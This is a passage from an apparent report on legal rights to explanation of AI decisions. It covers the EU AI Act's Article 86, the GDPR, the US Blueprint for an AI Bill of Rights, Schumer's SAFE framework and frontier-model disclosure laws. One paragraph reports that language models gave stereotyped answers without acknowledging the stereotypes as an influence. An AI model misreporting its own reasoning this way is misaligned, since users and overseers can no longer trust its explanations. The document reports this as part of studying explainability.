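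Real models have too many factors for that, but she could still test whatever she suspects. The limit on queries also partly answers the objection American businesses raised in Colorado, that people could use their scores to reconstruct the model. The queries would still run on the company's computer, so somebody would have to verify that it uses the same model for queries as for applications.

### Tests against legal requirements

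State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed people who work on AI and law explanations of an invented credit refusal, including SHAP values and counterfactual-style examples. They collected nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and wanted information that was missing. They disagreed on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods did. The experts cared most about whether an explanation let people exercise their rights. The study had too few participants to show how lawyers in general would judge such explanations, but the Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in the Dun & Bradstreet case a month later.

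Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reached a more favorable verdict using a very different approach. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as accuracy, stability and brevity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the three researchers revised every one against the literature. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision of the AI Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings with these requirements into a score between 0 and 1.

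For the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, the formula averages scores for faithfulness, brevity and robustness. SHAP gets full marks for faithfulness (1.0) and 3 out of 5 for brevity (0.6). Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, which counts half, and SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for both (0.8). Its average of 0.80 ranks first, ahead of Anchors (0.68), the counterfactual method DiCE (0.67) and LIME (0.40).

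The mark of 4 for resistance to manipulation is surprising, given that Slack and colleagues designed an attack specifically for SHAP. Even with the lowest possible mark of 1, though, SHAP would score 0.73 and still come first. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the ranking holds under small changes in the legal weights, but they did not vary the marks themselves, which are more debatable.

They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The two-factor example suggests why. SHAP's values are exact, so they should get the top score for faithfulness, but they would still lead the applicant to think she has to solve two problems when solving one would be enough. None of the listed properties measures whether a person can use an explanation to act or to dispute a decision, which is what the experts in the smaller study cared about.

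A single ranking may be the wrong goal, because Fresz and colleagues found that different areas of European law require different things from an explanation. A company director who relies on a model's advice must be able to check that the advice is plausible, a refused applicant needs an account of her own case, and a safety authority needs to know how the whole model behaves. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet any of these requirements, above all because LIME and SHAP do not guarantee a correct description of the model. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research on law and explainable AI fails to connect the two fields.

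Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, would rather not make explainability a legal requirement, since current methods often do not meet the conditions that would justify one and may never be able to. Górski would keep the right to an explanation but have it include a legal justification. In Górski's view, technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, for example, requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate financial information. Under Górski's proposal, a lender would have to explain why the applicant's income and debt were relevant and why together they justified a refusal, which a Shapley value of −20 does not do.

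Górski is right about what is missing, but a justification cannot replace the technical account. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a lender could write a persuasive paragraph about debt and income for almost any refusal, even if its model based the refusal on something else. Somebody still has to test the model to find out whether the paragraph is true.

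## Interpretable output and the right to explanation in the EU AI Act

When an employer uses AI to sort job applications, the EU's AI Act requires different explanations of the system for different readers. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must give the employer instructions and prepare a technical file for the authorities. A rejected applicant can seek an explanation only from the employer, which the Act calls the deployer. Under Article 86, she can ask what part the system played and what the decision was based on. The employer can often answer without knowing how the model works, which could be seen as a sensible feature of the article or as its main flaw.

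### A different account for each reader

| Provision | Who must act | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output it can interpret, and instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider and deployer | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits and override it |
| Annex IV | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's "general logic" |
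| Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13, as published by the European Commission, requires the instructions to state how accurate the system was in testing, what could make it less accurate, and which foreseeable uses could endanger people's rights. Other items, such as the system's performance for particular groups and its technical means of explaining an output, are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A hiring tool that only prints a score has no technical means of explanation to describe, but the employer must still be able to interpret the score.

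Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system, such as recruiters, be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, resist the habit of trusting it, and disregard it when they see fit. As with Article 13, they can do this without seeing inside the model.

Annex IV requires the most technical detail. The provider has to document the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how much its parameters matter. This documentation covers the system as a whole, so the provider doesn't have to trace how it handled any one application. The applicant doesn't receive the documentation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) suggests that she might find it easier to ask a national court for the documentation, logs and instructions than to argue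 that Article 86 applies. However, she would have to go to court instead of just writing to the employer, as Article 86 allows.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the right to explanation to "any affected person", but it is unclear whether that includes companies. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for Austria's social affairs ministry, advises deployers to assume that it does. It gives the example of a small firm that loses a vital loan because of an AI credit score, but concedes that the Act's entry on credit scoring mentions only natural persons.

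The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It excludes systems listed under point 2 of the annex, on critical infrastructure. Article 6(3) also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare a human assessment, so Article 86 gives no right to an explanation of them. AlgoSoc's article warns that operators may use these exemptions to avoid the Act's safeguards. Hiring tools are less likely to qualify for an exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring a candidate from her work history is almost certainly profiling.

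The right to an explanation applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on that output, and the commentators Feiler and Forgó infer that a system which only helps to prepare a decision may fall outside the article. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot override the article, and that any significant influence on the outcome is enough. Their reading seems better, because the legislators left "mainly" out of the binding text.

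The article is harder to apply when one company computes a score and another acts on it. Hospes and colleagues think a person refused a phone contract could probably demand the explanation from the credit agency, because the agency operates the system. This reading follows the SCHUFA judgment's logic but fits poorly with the article's wording, which refers to a decision "taken by the deployer".

Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" make her own view relevant. The European Parliament wanted to include harm to "socio-economic well-being", but the final text omits it, and commentators disagree about whether purely financial losses count. An applicant who suspects discrimination should easily meet this condition, but someone whose life insurance costs slightly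 more may have to argue that the increase is a harm of the required kind.

### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". According to Hospes and colleagues, this covers at what stage and for what purpose the employer used the system, how much freedom the recruiter had to depart from the output, and how she used that freedom in the case at hand.

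The Act does not define "the main elements of the decision taken". Parliament's draft would have entitled people to the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data". The final text replaces "parameters" with the broader "elements" and omits the reference to input data, so a deployer could argue that it need not reveal which data the system used. Hospes and colleagues reject this argument. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant can hardly object to data she doesn't know about.

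They also expect the deployer to say how much weight each important factor had, because the weights can reveal discrimination. The legal scholar Hacker doubts that Article 86 generally requires deployers to identify the most influential inputs, but accepts that they must when those inputs are among the main elements. This disagreement may matter little in practice, because if five missing years on a CV led to a rejection, it is hard to see why they would not count as a main element.

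The article sets no deadline, format or fee. Hospes and colleagues recommend using the GDPR's rules, under which the answer is normally free and due within a month, with up to two more months for complex requests. They also recommend giving fuller explanations for decisions with more serious consequences.

### Overlap with the GDPR

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and software scores each application from 0 to 100. If the software rejects everyone below 70 and nobody reads those applications, the rejected applicants have the GDPR right to an explanation. If a recruiter instead reads all 400 applications with the scores beside them, that right probably doesn't apply, unless she follows the scores so closely that her review is a formality. Article 86 of the AI Act can still apply, because it covers decisions a human makes with the help of an AI system.

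| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a human using the output | Mostly outside | Inside, if the output mattered |
| Which systems | Any automated processing | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except point 2 |
| Which data | Personal data | Any data |
| What to explain | The logic involved and the consequences | The system's role and the decision's main elements |

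According to AlgoSoc's article, Article 86 is most useful in cases that the GDPR misses, such as fraud detection in which an algorithm picks people out and officials then investigate them. That describes the Dutch SyRI system fairly well. However, Article 86 requires a decision with significant effects, and it is doubtful that being picked for an investigation counts as one. A person picked out this way might have no right to an explanation until the authority cuts her benefits.

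Paragraph 2 allows exceptions and restrictions under EU law, or under national law that complies with it. A member state might, for example, limit what the police have to explain. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right to an explanation does.

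Hospes and colleagues think the two rights can exist side by side because their contents differ. For instance, the GDPR does not expressly require anyone to explain the system's role. They acknowledge that the drafting history counts against their view. Parliament's version said that the new right applied regardless of the GDPR, but the legislators replaced that sentence with what is now Article 86(3). Still, the words "to the extent" in that paragraph suggest comparing the rights item by item, so that the GDPR would cover the logic and Article 86 would add whatever is missing. Until the Court of Justice decides, an applicant can cite both rights without disadvantage.

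Article 86 is likely to matter more in hiring, education, insurance and public benefits than in lending, where borrowers have a separate right to an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive.

### A rejection letter that meets the wording

Suppose the recruiter reads every application, and an applicant who scores 61 doesn't get an interview. She asks for an explanation. The employer replies that its software compares applications with the job description and gave hers 61 out of 100, and that a recruiter then read it together with the score. It says the main elements of the decision were that she has managed staff for only two years, while most of those invited have done so for at least five, and that she has no German certificate.

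The letter covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To write it, the employer needed only the score, the vendor's description of the product and the recruiter's notes, and did not have to know whether the software was a points table or a neural network, or what lowered the score.

One can defend this focus because the employer made the decision, so the applicant needs the employer's reasons. She can also act on them, for example by sending a German certificate if she has one. Hospes and colleagues point out that Article 86 does not require a complete account of a model's parameters, and that such an account could make the explanation harder to understand. On this view, the limits of explainable AI do not justify refusing an explanation.

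The same letter could also comply in name only. Perhaps the recruiter spent twenty seconds on each application and looked for faults in those with low scores. She may sincerely believe that the certificate mattered, although she invited three people who lacked it but had scored above 85. The applicant's score may have been low because her CV had a gap after she had a child. In that case the software's score largely determined the decision, and the letter leaves out both the software's influence and the likely discrimination.

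The employer could find this out without looking inside the model, by counting how often the recruiter invites people with low scores and by running the software again with the gap removed from the CV. If she almost never departs from the scores, an honest account of the system's role should include that fact. Hospes and colleagues' interpretation lends some support to this, since it covers how the recruiter used her freedom in the individual case. But the article does not require employers to run either test, and the applicant cannot run them.

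BEUC fears that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, biased data or poor validation, and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment applies to Article 86 too, because both the GDPR and Article 86 use the word "meaningful". The judgment's emphasis on what people can do with an explanation fits recital 171, but the GDPR requires meaningful information about "the logic involved", a phrase that Article 86 does not contain.

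An employer that bought its software would also find it hard to provide everything on BEUC's list. The employer can report how its recruiters used the scores, but the provider holds the evidence about training data and validation. Complaining to an authority is therefore the more promising part of BEUC's plan. An applicant who receives a suspicious letter can give the authority a reason to examine the technical file, which she could not usefully check alone even if she had it.

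### How information gets lost on the way to the applicant

Suppose the provider built the hiring tool on another company's general-purpose language model. The model's developer must document its capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on it. But the developer knows nothing about this employer's vacancies and cannot fully explain why the model would rate one CV below another. The provider adds its own instructions and scoring rules and tests the finished tool. It gives the test results to the employer, but puts its description of the tool's general logic in the file for the authorities.

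Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their obligations in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the right to explanation is in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Parliament's draft had tied the explanation for affected people to Article 13, and the final text dropped the link. A provider could therefore argue that it must help the employer operate and supervise the tool, but doesn't have to help the employer explain a rejection.

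Hospes and colleagues respond that the provisions still depend on each other, since a deployer cannot explain an output that it cannot interpret. This is true in practice, but the applicant's right is against the employer, and she cannot use it to make the provider hand anything over. A careful employer would use the purchase contract to require the provider to supply the information needed to explain the output.

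Some providers will include an explanation function. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as a source of the information that Article 13 requires. If the provider uses SHAP, the employer might see −13 next to "management experience" and tell the applicant that her limited experience lowered her score. The employer and the applicant might not know which reference group the number is based on.

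People affected by a decision may never ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III helps make decisions about them, and recital 93 adds that deployers should mention the right to an explanation. Hospes and colleagues propose giving people this information no later than the notice of the decision. BEUC wants deployers to provide the explanation without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to provide one.

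### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus package that amends the AI Act, postponed most of these duties in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those sections contain Articles 13 and 14, the duty to prepare the Annex IV documentation, and the duty to tell people about the system. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as safety components, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

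Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's remaining provisions kept their starting date of 2 August 2026. Going by Article 86's place in the Act, the right to an explanation already applies.

A job applicant who tried to use the right to explanation now would still face a problem, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no high-risk system legally exists yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

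The transitional rule is a bigger obstacle to enforcing Article 86. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if the design of those systems changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, and every hiring tool in use today will have entered service before the date for such tools, 2 December 2027. Article 86 has therefore probably started to apply without giving anyone a right they can enforce. Employers that keep their old tools could also remain exempt after 2027. Whether they do may depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change to its design.

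Official guidance does not appear to resolve any of this. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the guidelines the Commission has published or must still produce, including those on which systems are high-risk, and none is about Article 86.

Two Bulgarian cases have brought Article 86 before the Court of Justice. In one, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the article covered its automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court sent 17 questions, including whether a court may demand the source code and the algorithm (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The customer's argument looks weak regardless of timing, because phone billing does not obviously match anything in Annex III.

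The other case is a dispute between two insurers in which a court expert used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. The Sofia court asks whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm or need only have checked the result against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar expects the Court of Justice to look for something in between, since software companies would not disclose everything and a purely personal check would make the explanation worth very little.

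The Sofia court also asked whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that did not yet apply. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) thought in May that neither case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". The general starting date has since passed, but both disputes began before it.

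## Calls for explainable AI in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the SAFE Innovation Framework

While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Americans could demand reasons for a refused loan but had no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. In October 2022 the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights proposed explanations wherever software affects people's lives. In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called on Congress to make AI explainable in his SAFE Innovation Framework. Neither became law. The release of ChatGPT between the two helps explain why the White House focused mainly on software that judges individuals, while Schumer focused on systems that answer questions.

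### What the Blueprint promised

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles, including "Notice and Explanation". Under this principle, people should know when an organization uses an automated system, and understand how and why it contributed to a decision about them. This applies even if the system was only one input, such as a score that a recruiter reads before rejecting someone. The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether it is a points table or a neural network.

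The White House office gave four examples of harm:

- An older client with disabilities lost home care funded by Medicaid, a public health insurance program. Her lawyer couldn't find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.
- Officials opened a child welfare investigation because of an algorithm, without ever telling the parent that they were collecting data for it.
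- Police put people on a watch list based on predictions of gun violence and explained nothing to them or the public.
- A benefits system turned people down because of data entry errors and other flaws, which came to light only after someone demanded an explanation.

These people mostly lacked basic information, such as whether an algorithm was involved and what data it used. The agencies could have provided that without advances in explainable AI.

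The standards for a good explanation are more demanding. An explanation should come with the decision or soon afterwards, and suit its purpose and audience, since someone preparing an appeal may need different information from an expert. The organization should test whether people can understand it and act on it. The explanation should accurately reflect the factors behind the decision, though it can simplify them if the simplification is scientifically supportable, and it should include an error range where appropriate. A bank using LIME might therefore have to disclose how far LIME's approximation differs from the bank's actual model.

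For high-risk settings such as criminal justice, the office went further and wrote that "only fully transparent models should be used". This is close to Rudin's position on readable models and would exclude large neural networks from bail decisions.

The Blueprint's notice and explanation principle also calls on organizations to publish assessments of how valid their explanations are. It lets organizations do these assessments themselves, whereas the Blueprint calls for independent evaluation of safety and discrimination.

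The Blueprint was not binding, and a disclaimer at the front states that it is not US government policy and creates no enforceable rights. The disclaimer also allows law enforcement to withhold notice to protect its sources and methods, which could exempt the watch list in the office's example. Ramachandram and colleagues overstate the Blueprint's status when they write that it "establishes interpretability as a fundamental civil right".

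### Schumer's speech and his one-page framework

Schumer launched the SAFE Innovation Framework on 21 June 2023 in a speech hosted and transcribed by the think tank CSIS (2023). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. He called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI, and said users should be able to ask why a system chose one answer "over some other answer that also could have been a possibility". He wanted to require companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave an answer and where the answer came from. He did not want to make companies reveal their algorithms, because he thought this would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries.

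Explaining why a model gave an answer is different from identifying where the answer came from. A chatbot that searches the web can link to a page, and the user can check whether the page supports the answer. But the link does not show that the model relied on the page, or why it selected that page over one that contradicted it.

The written version, Schumer's *SAFE Innovation Framework*, is much more modest. Under the heading "Explain", it proposes to determine what information the federal government needs from developers and deployers, and what the public needs to know about a system, data or content. A company could satisfy a law of that kind by publishing its training sources and test results, without explaining why its system gave any particular answer.

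| | Blueprint | Launch speech | One-page framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Software that scores or sorts people | A chatbot | Any AI system |
| Who receives information | Mainly the person affected | The user | The government and the public |
| What they receive | How and why the system contributed to a decision | Why it gave this answer and where the answer came from | Information that Congress would still have to specify |

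### Why a chatbot is harder to explain than a score

A bank can give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation because its model has two possible outcomes and a limited set of named inputs. If that explanation isn't good enough, the bank may be able to switch to an interpretable model.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of 100 tokens. Schumer's user could pick one alternative answer, and the developer could calculate the probability the model assigned to each of the two. But this would only confirm which answer had the higher probability, and the user wanted to know why.

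The developer could also change words in the question to see which of them mattered. But the answer also depends on what the model learned in training, and retraining a frontier model without a particular book to find out what that book contributed would be expensive. Asking the model for its reasons may not be reliable either. TIME reported in the week of the speech that researchers had asked two language models questions that invited stereotyped answers. The models tended to answer in line with the stereotypes but did not mention them as an influence.

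The same model can be easier or harder to explain depending on how people use it. An employer that uses a language model to score job applications can offer counterfactual explanations without knowing how the model computes the scores. The Blueprint's approach of basing requirements on what is at stake for people therefore seems more workable than one rule for every AI answer.

### What the Senate heard

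Schumer and three other senators held a three-hour forum on transparency, explainability and copyright on 29 November 2023. It was held behind closed doors, but Schumer released the witnesses' statements, according to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023). About half of the 19 witnesses came from music, film, broadcasting or news, and the discussion of copyright left less time for explainability.

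Rudin, one of the witnesses, proposed the most specific rule. In the statement *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin asked for a ban on black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model can match their accuracy. The rule would apply to data that fit in a spreadsheet, such as criminal or credit records. Rudin's laboratory had helped develop a points table for predicting seizures in critically ill patients, and Rudin reported that it was as accurate as any black box that could be built from the same data.

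Rudin's other example was a 2018 competition using loan data from FICO. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they thought an accurate readable model was impossible. Later algorithms used the same data to produce models that fit on an index card and were as accurate as deep learning. This is good evidence against assuming that lenders need black boxes. Rudin's rule would still be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to decide how thoroughly a lender must search for a readable model before claiming that none is good enough.

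Mike Capps, who co-founded a company that sells explainable AI, recommended keeping past cases instead of compressing them into a neural network. Capps explained that, to decide on a loan, the system would find the ten most similar past applicants. If the lender had approved all ten, the answer would be clear, and if it had approved only six, the system could report that the decision was uncertain. An applicant might find this easy to follow, but somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and the old decisions may have been unfair.

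Capps quoted Schumer's speech approvingly but thought a black box was probably good enough for a customer service chatbot. Rudin also accepted that language generation benefits from very complex models. Both witnesses thus supported explainability for parole and credit decisions but gave little support to requiring it for the kind of system Schumer had described.

Other witnesses focused on what people could do with information about AI. In *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, Turner Lee (2023) called for readable disclosures about high-risk systems and a right for people harmed by AI to sue, a remedy the Blueprint lacked. Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined stressed that outsiders need to verify that AI systems are safe (OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

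By the end of the forum, Schumer's position was closer to the Blueprint's. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he still wanted people to understand why AI systems produce their answers, but now "especially in high-impact areas like finance, health care, and criminal justice".

### What the Senate roadmap kept

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". Eleven months earlier, Schumer had said that Congress needed to require explanations from companies.

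The roadmap is firmer about existing law. The senators wrote that an opaque system may be unacceptable where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. They suggested giving regulators access to the information they need to enforce such laws and, if necessary, requiring explainability for particular high-risk uses. This resembles the consumer bureau's position on credit at the time.

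The senators also wanted Congress to fund explainability research, as part of a proposed increase in federal spending on non-defense AI to at least $32 billion a year. Engadget's *Chuck Schumer is dropping the ball on regulating AI* criticized them for proposing to spend so much while leaving regulation to committees. When he launched the SAFE framework, Schumer expected legislation within months, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law.

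### Is full explainability a reasonable demand?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint, told TIME that Congress should demand explainable systems and leave the methods to innovation. On this view, a requirement can be useful before anyone knows how to meet it, because it gives companies a reason to find out. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, expected such a law to either stifle innovation or go unenforced. She compared using existing tools on neural networks to reading tea leaves.

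The policy writer Dean Ball raises a more fundamental objection in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. Training searches for whatever works, whether or not people can understand it. Ball also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run every step. If neural networks are like this, no short and complete explanation of them exists. Ball concludes that rules based on an expectation of perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well".

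This is a strong argument against requiring a complete account of a frontier model. However, the Blueprint accepts simplified explanations, and Schumer said that the average person doesn't need to know an algorithm's inner workings. Even a system too complicated to summarize can allow clear answers to narrow questions, such as whether one fewer late payment would have changed a bank's decision. Ball's essay is consistent with this, since it predicts that engineers will make neural networks fairly predictable and that researchers will understand more of them.

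Ball's argument also does not show that courts or lenders need neural networks. Garrett and Rudin, in *Letter to White House*, argued that requiring transparent AI in criminal justice would sacrifice nothing. They may be right about bail decisions, and Ball may be right about chatbots, because readable models can compete with neural networks at making predictions from criminal records but not at writing text.

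The R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* favors regulating the outcomes of AI systems rather than their design. This approach can help combat discrimination, but the Medicaid client could not have learned from outcome statistics why she lost her care.

### What happened to the proposals

The Biden administration, which wrote the Blueprint, built on it in the president's 2023 executive order on AI and the budget office's guidance to agencies, according to *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024). The guidance required federal agencies to notify people when AI led to certain adverse decisions about them, but only encouraged agencies to explain those decisions.

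*Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) looked for the Blueprint's effects in the public records of 15 federal departments. Only five departments mentioned it by name. Twelve had taken steps in line with its principles, but often for reasons that predated it, such as earlier executive orders. This is weak support for the view that aspirational language leads to law, although the study covered only about the Blueprint's first year.

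President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In April, new guidance from the budget office kept human review and appeals for people affected by high-impact AI, but dropped the separate requirement to notify them of adverse decisions. The Blueprint had no legal force, so it did not need to be repealed. Its launch announcement by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, is now in an online archive that is no longer updated.

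The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 returned to explainability, this time as a research problem. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output, which was essentially Schumer's question. It mainly warns that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA, the agency behind the earlier explainable AI research, lead a program to advance interpretability and methods for controlling AI systems and protecting them from attack. Ball helped draft the plan while working at the same White House office that had produced the Blueprint.

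The plan is more realistic about frontier models than Schumer's speech was, because it funds research into explanations that companies can't yet provide. But it offers nothing to people who lose a benefit or a job because of a simple scoring system, even though such systems can already be explained. States have started to address this with their own laws on automated decisions. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

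The Action Plan also called for changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST was still revising in late 2026. The framework is voluntary, so even a stricter definition of explainability would not entitle anyone to an explanation.

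## Disclosure duties for developers of frontier models

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to document their models, publish some of that documentation, and report serious incidents to officials. None requires a developer to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In this respect, the laws are closer to Schumer's one-page framework than to the speech that launched it.

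### What the EU requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 53 gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
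- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Only the last of these must be public. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

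A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter centres on a form with entries such as the model's size, training data and energy use. Each entry indicates whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years and normally answer requests from those companies within 14 days. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider making any of this information public, so the disclosure is mostly to officials and business customers. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

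That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It requires the developer to write a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit the risks of its models, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. The developer has to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is about catastrophic risk, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

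California requires developers to publish much more than the EU does. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a large developer must publish a safety framework that also covers how it uses its models internally. With each new model, it must publish a report covering the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

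Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely adopted it. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments then aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January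 2027. Like SB 53, it has two tiers of duties, with the heavier ones for "large frontier developers", as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department could demand more detailed disclosures without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

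| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summary of training content; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework and other risk documents |
| For officials only | Technical documentation; full safety framework and model reports; incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | Filed disclosures; incidents |
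| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

### How close the laws come to requiring an explanation

Annex XI of the AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to explain a model's internals. It lists what the technical documentation must contain, including what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Nobody can state the relevance of each weight in a frontier model, and the words "as applicable" allow the provider to omit this. The documentation also goes to authorities rather than the public.

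The "good understanding" in Article 53 refers to how well companies building on a model understand its capabilities and limitations, which a developer can learn by testing the model from outside. California requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk. The developer can describe research on the model's internal workings, but the law doesn't require it to do such research. The EU code's safety chapter mentions insight into a model's written reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

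A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without knowing how its model produces its answers, if it ran the required tests and reported them honestly. The laws also give nothing to a rejected job applicant, who can ask only the employer for an explanation.

### Why legislators chose documents

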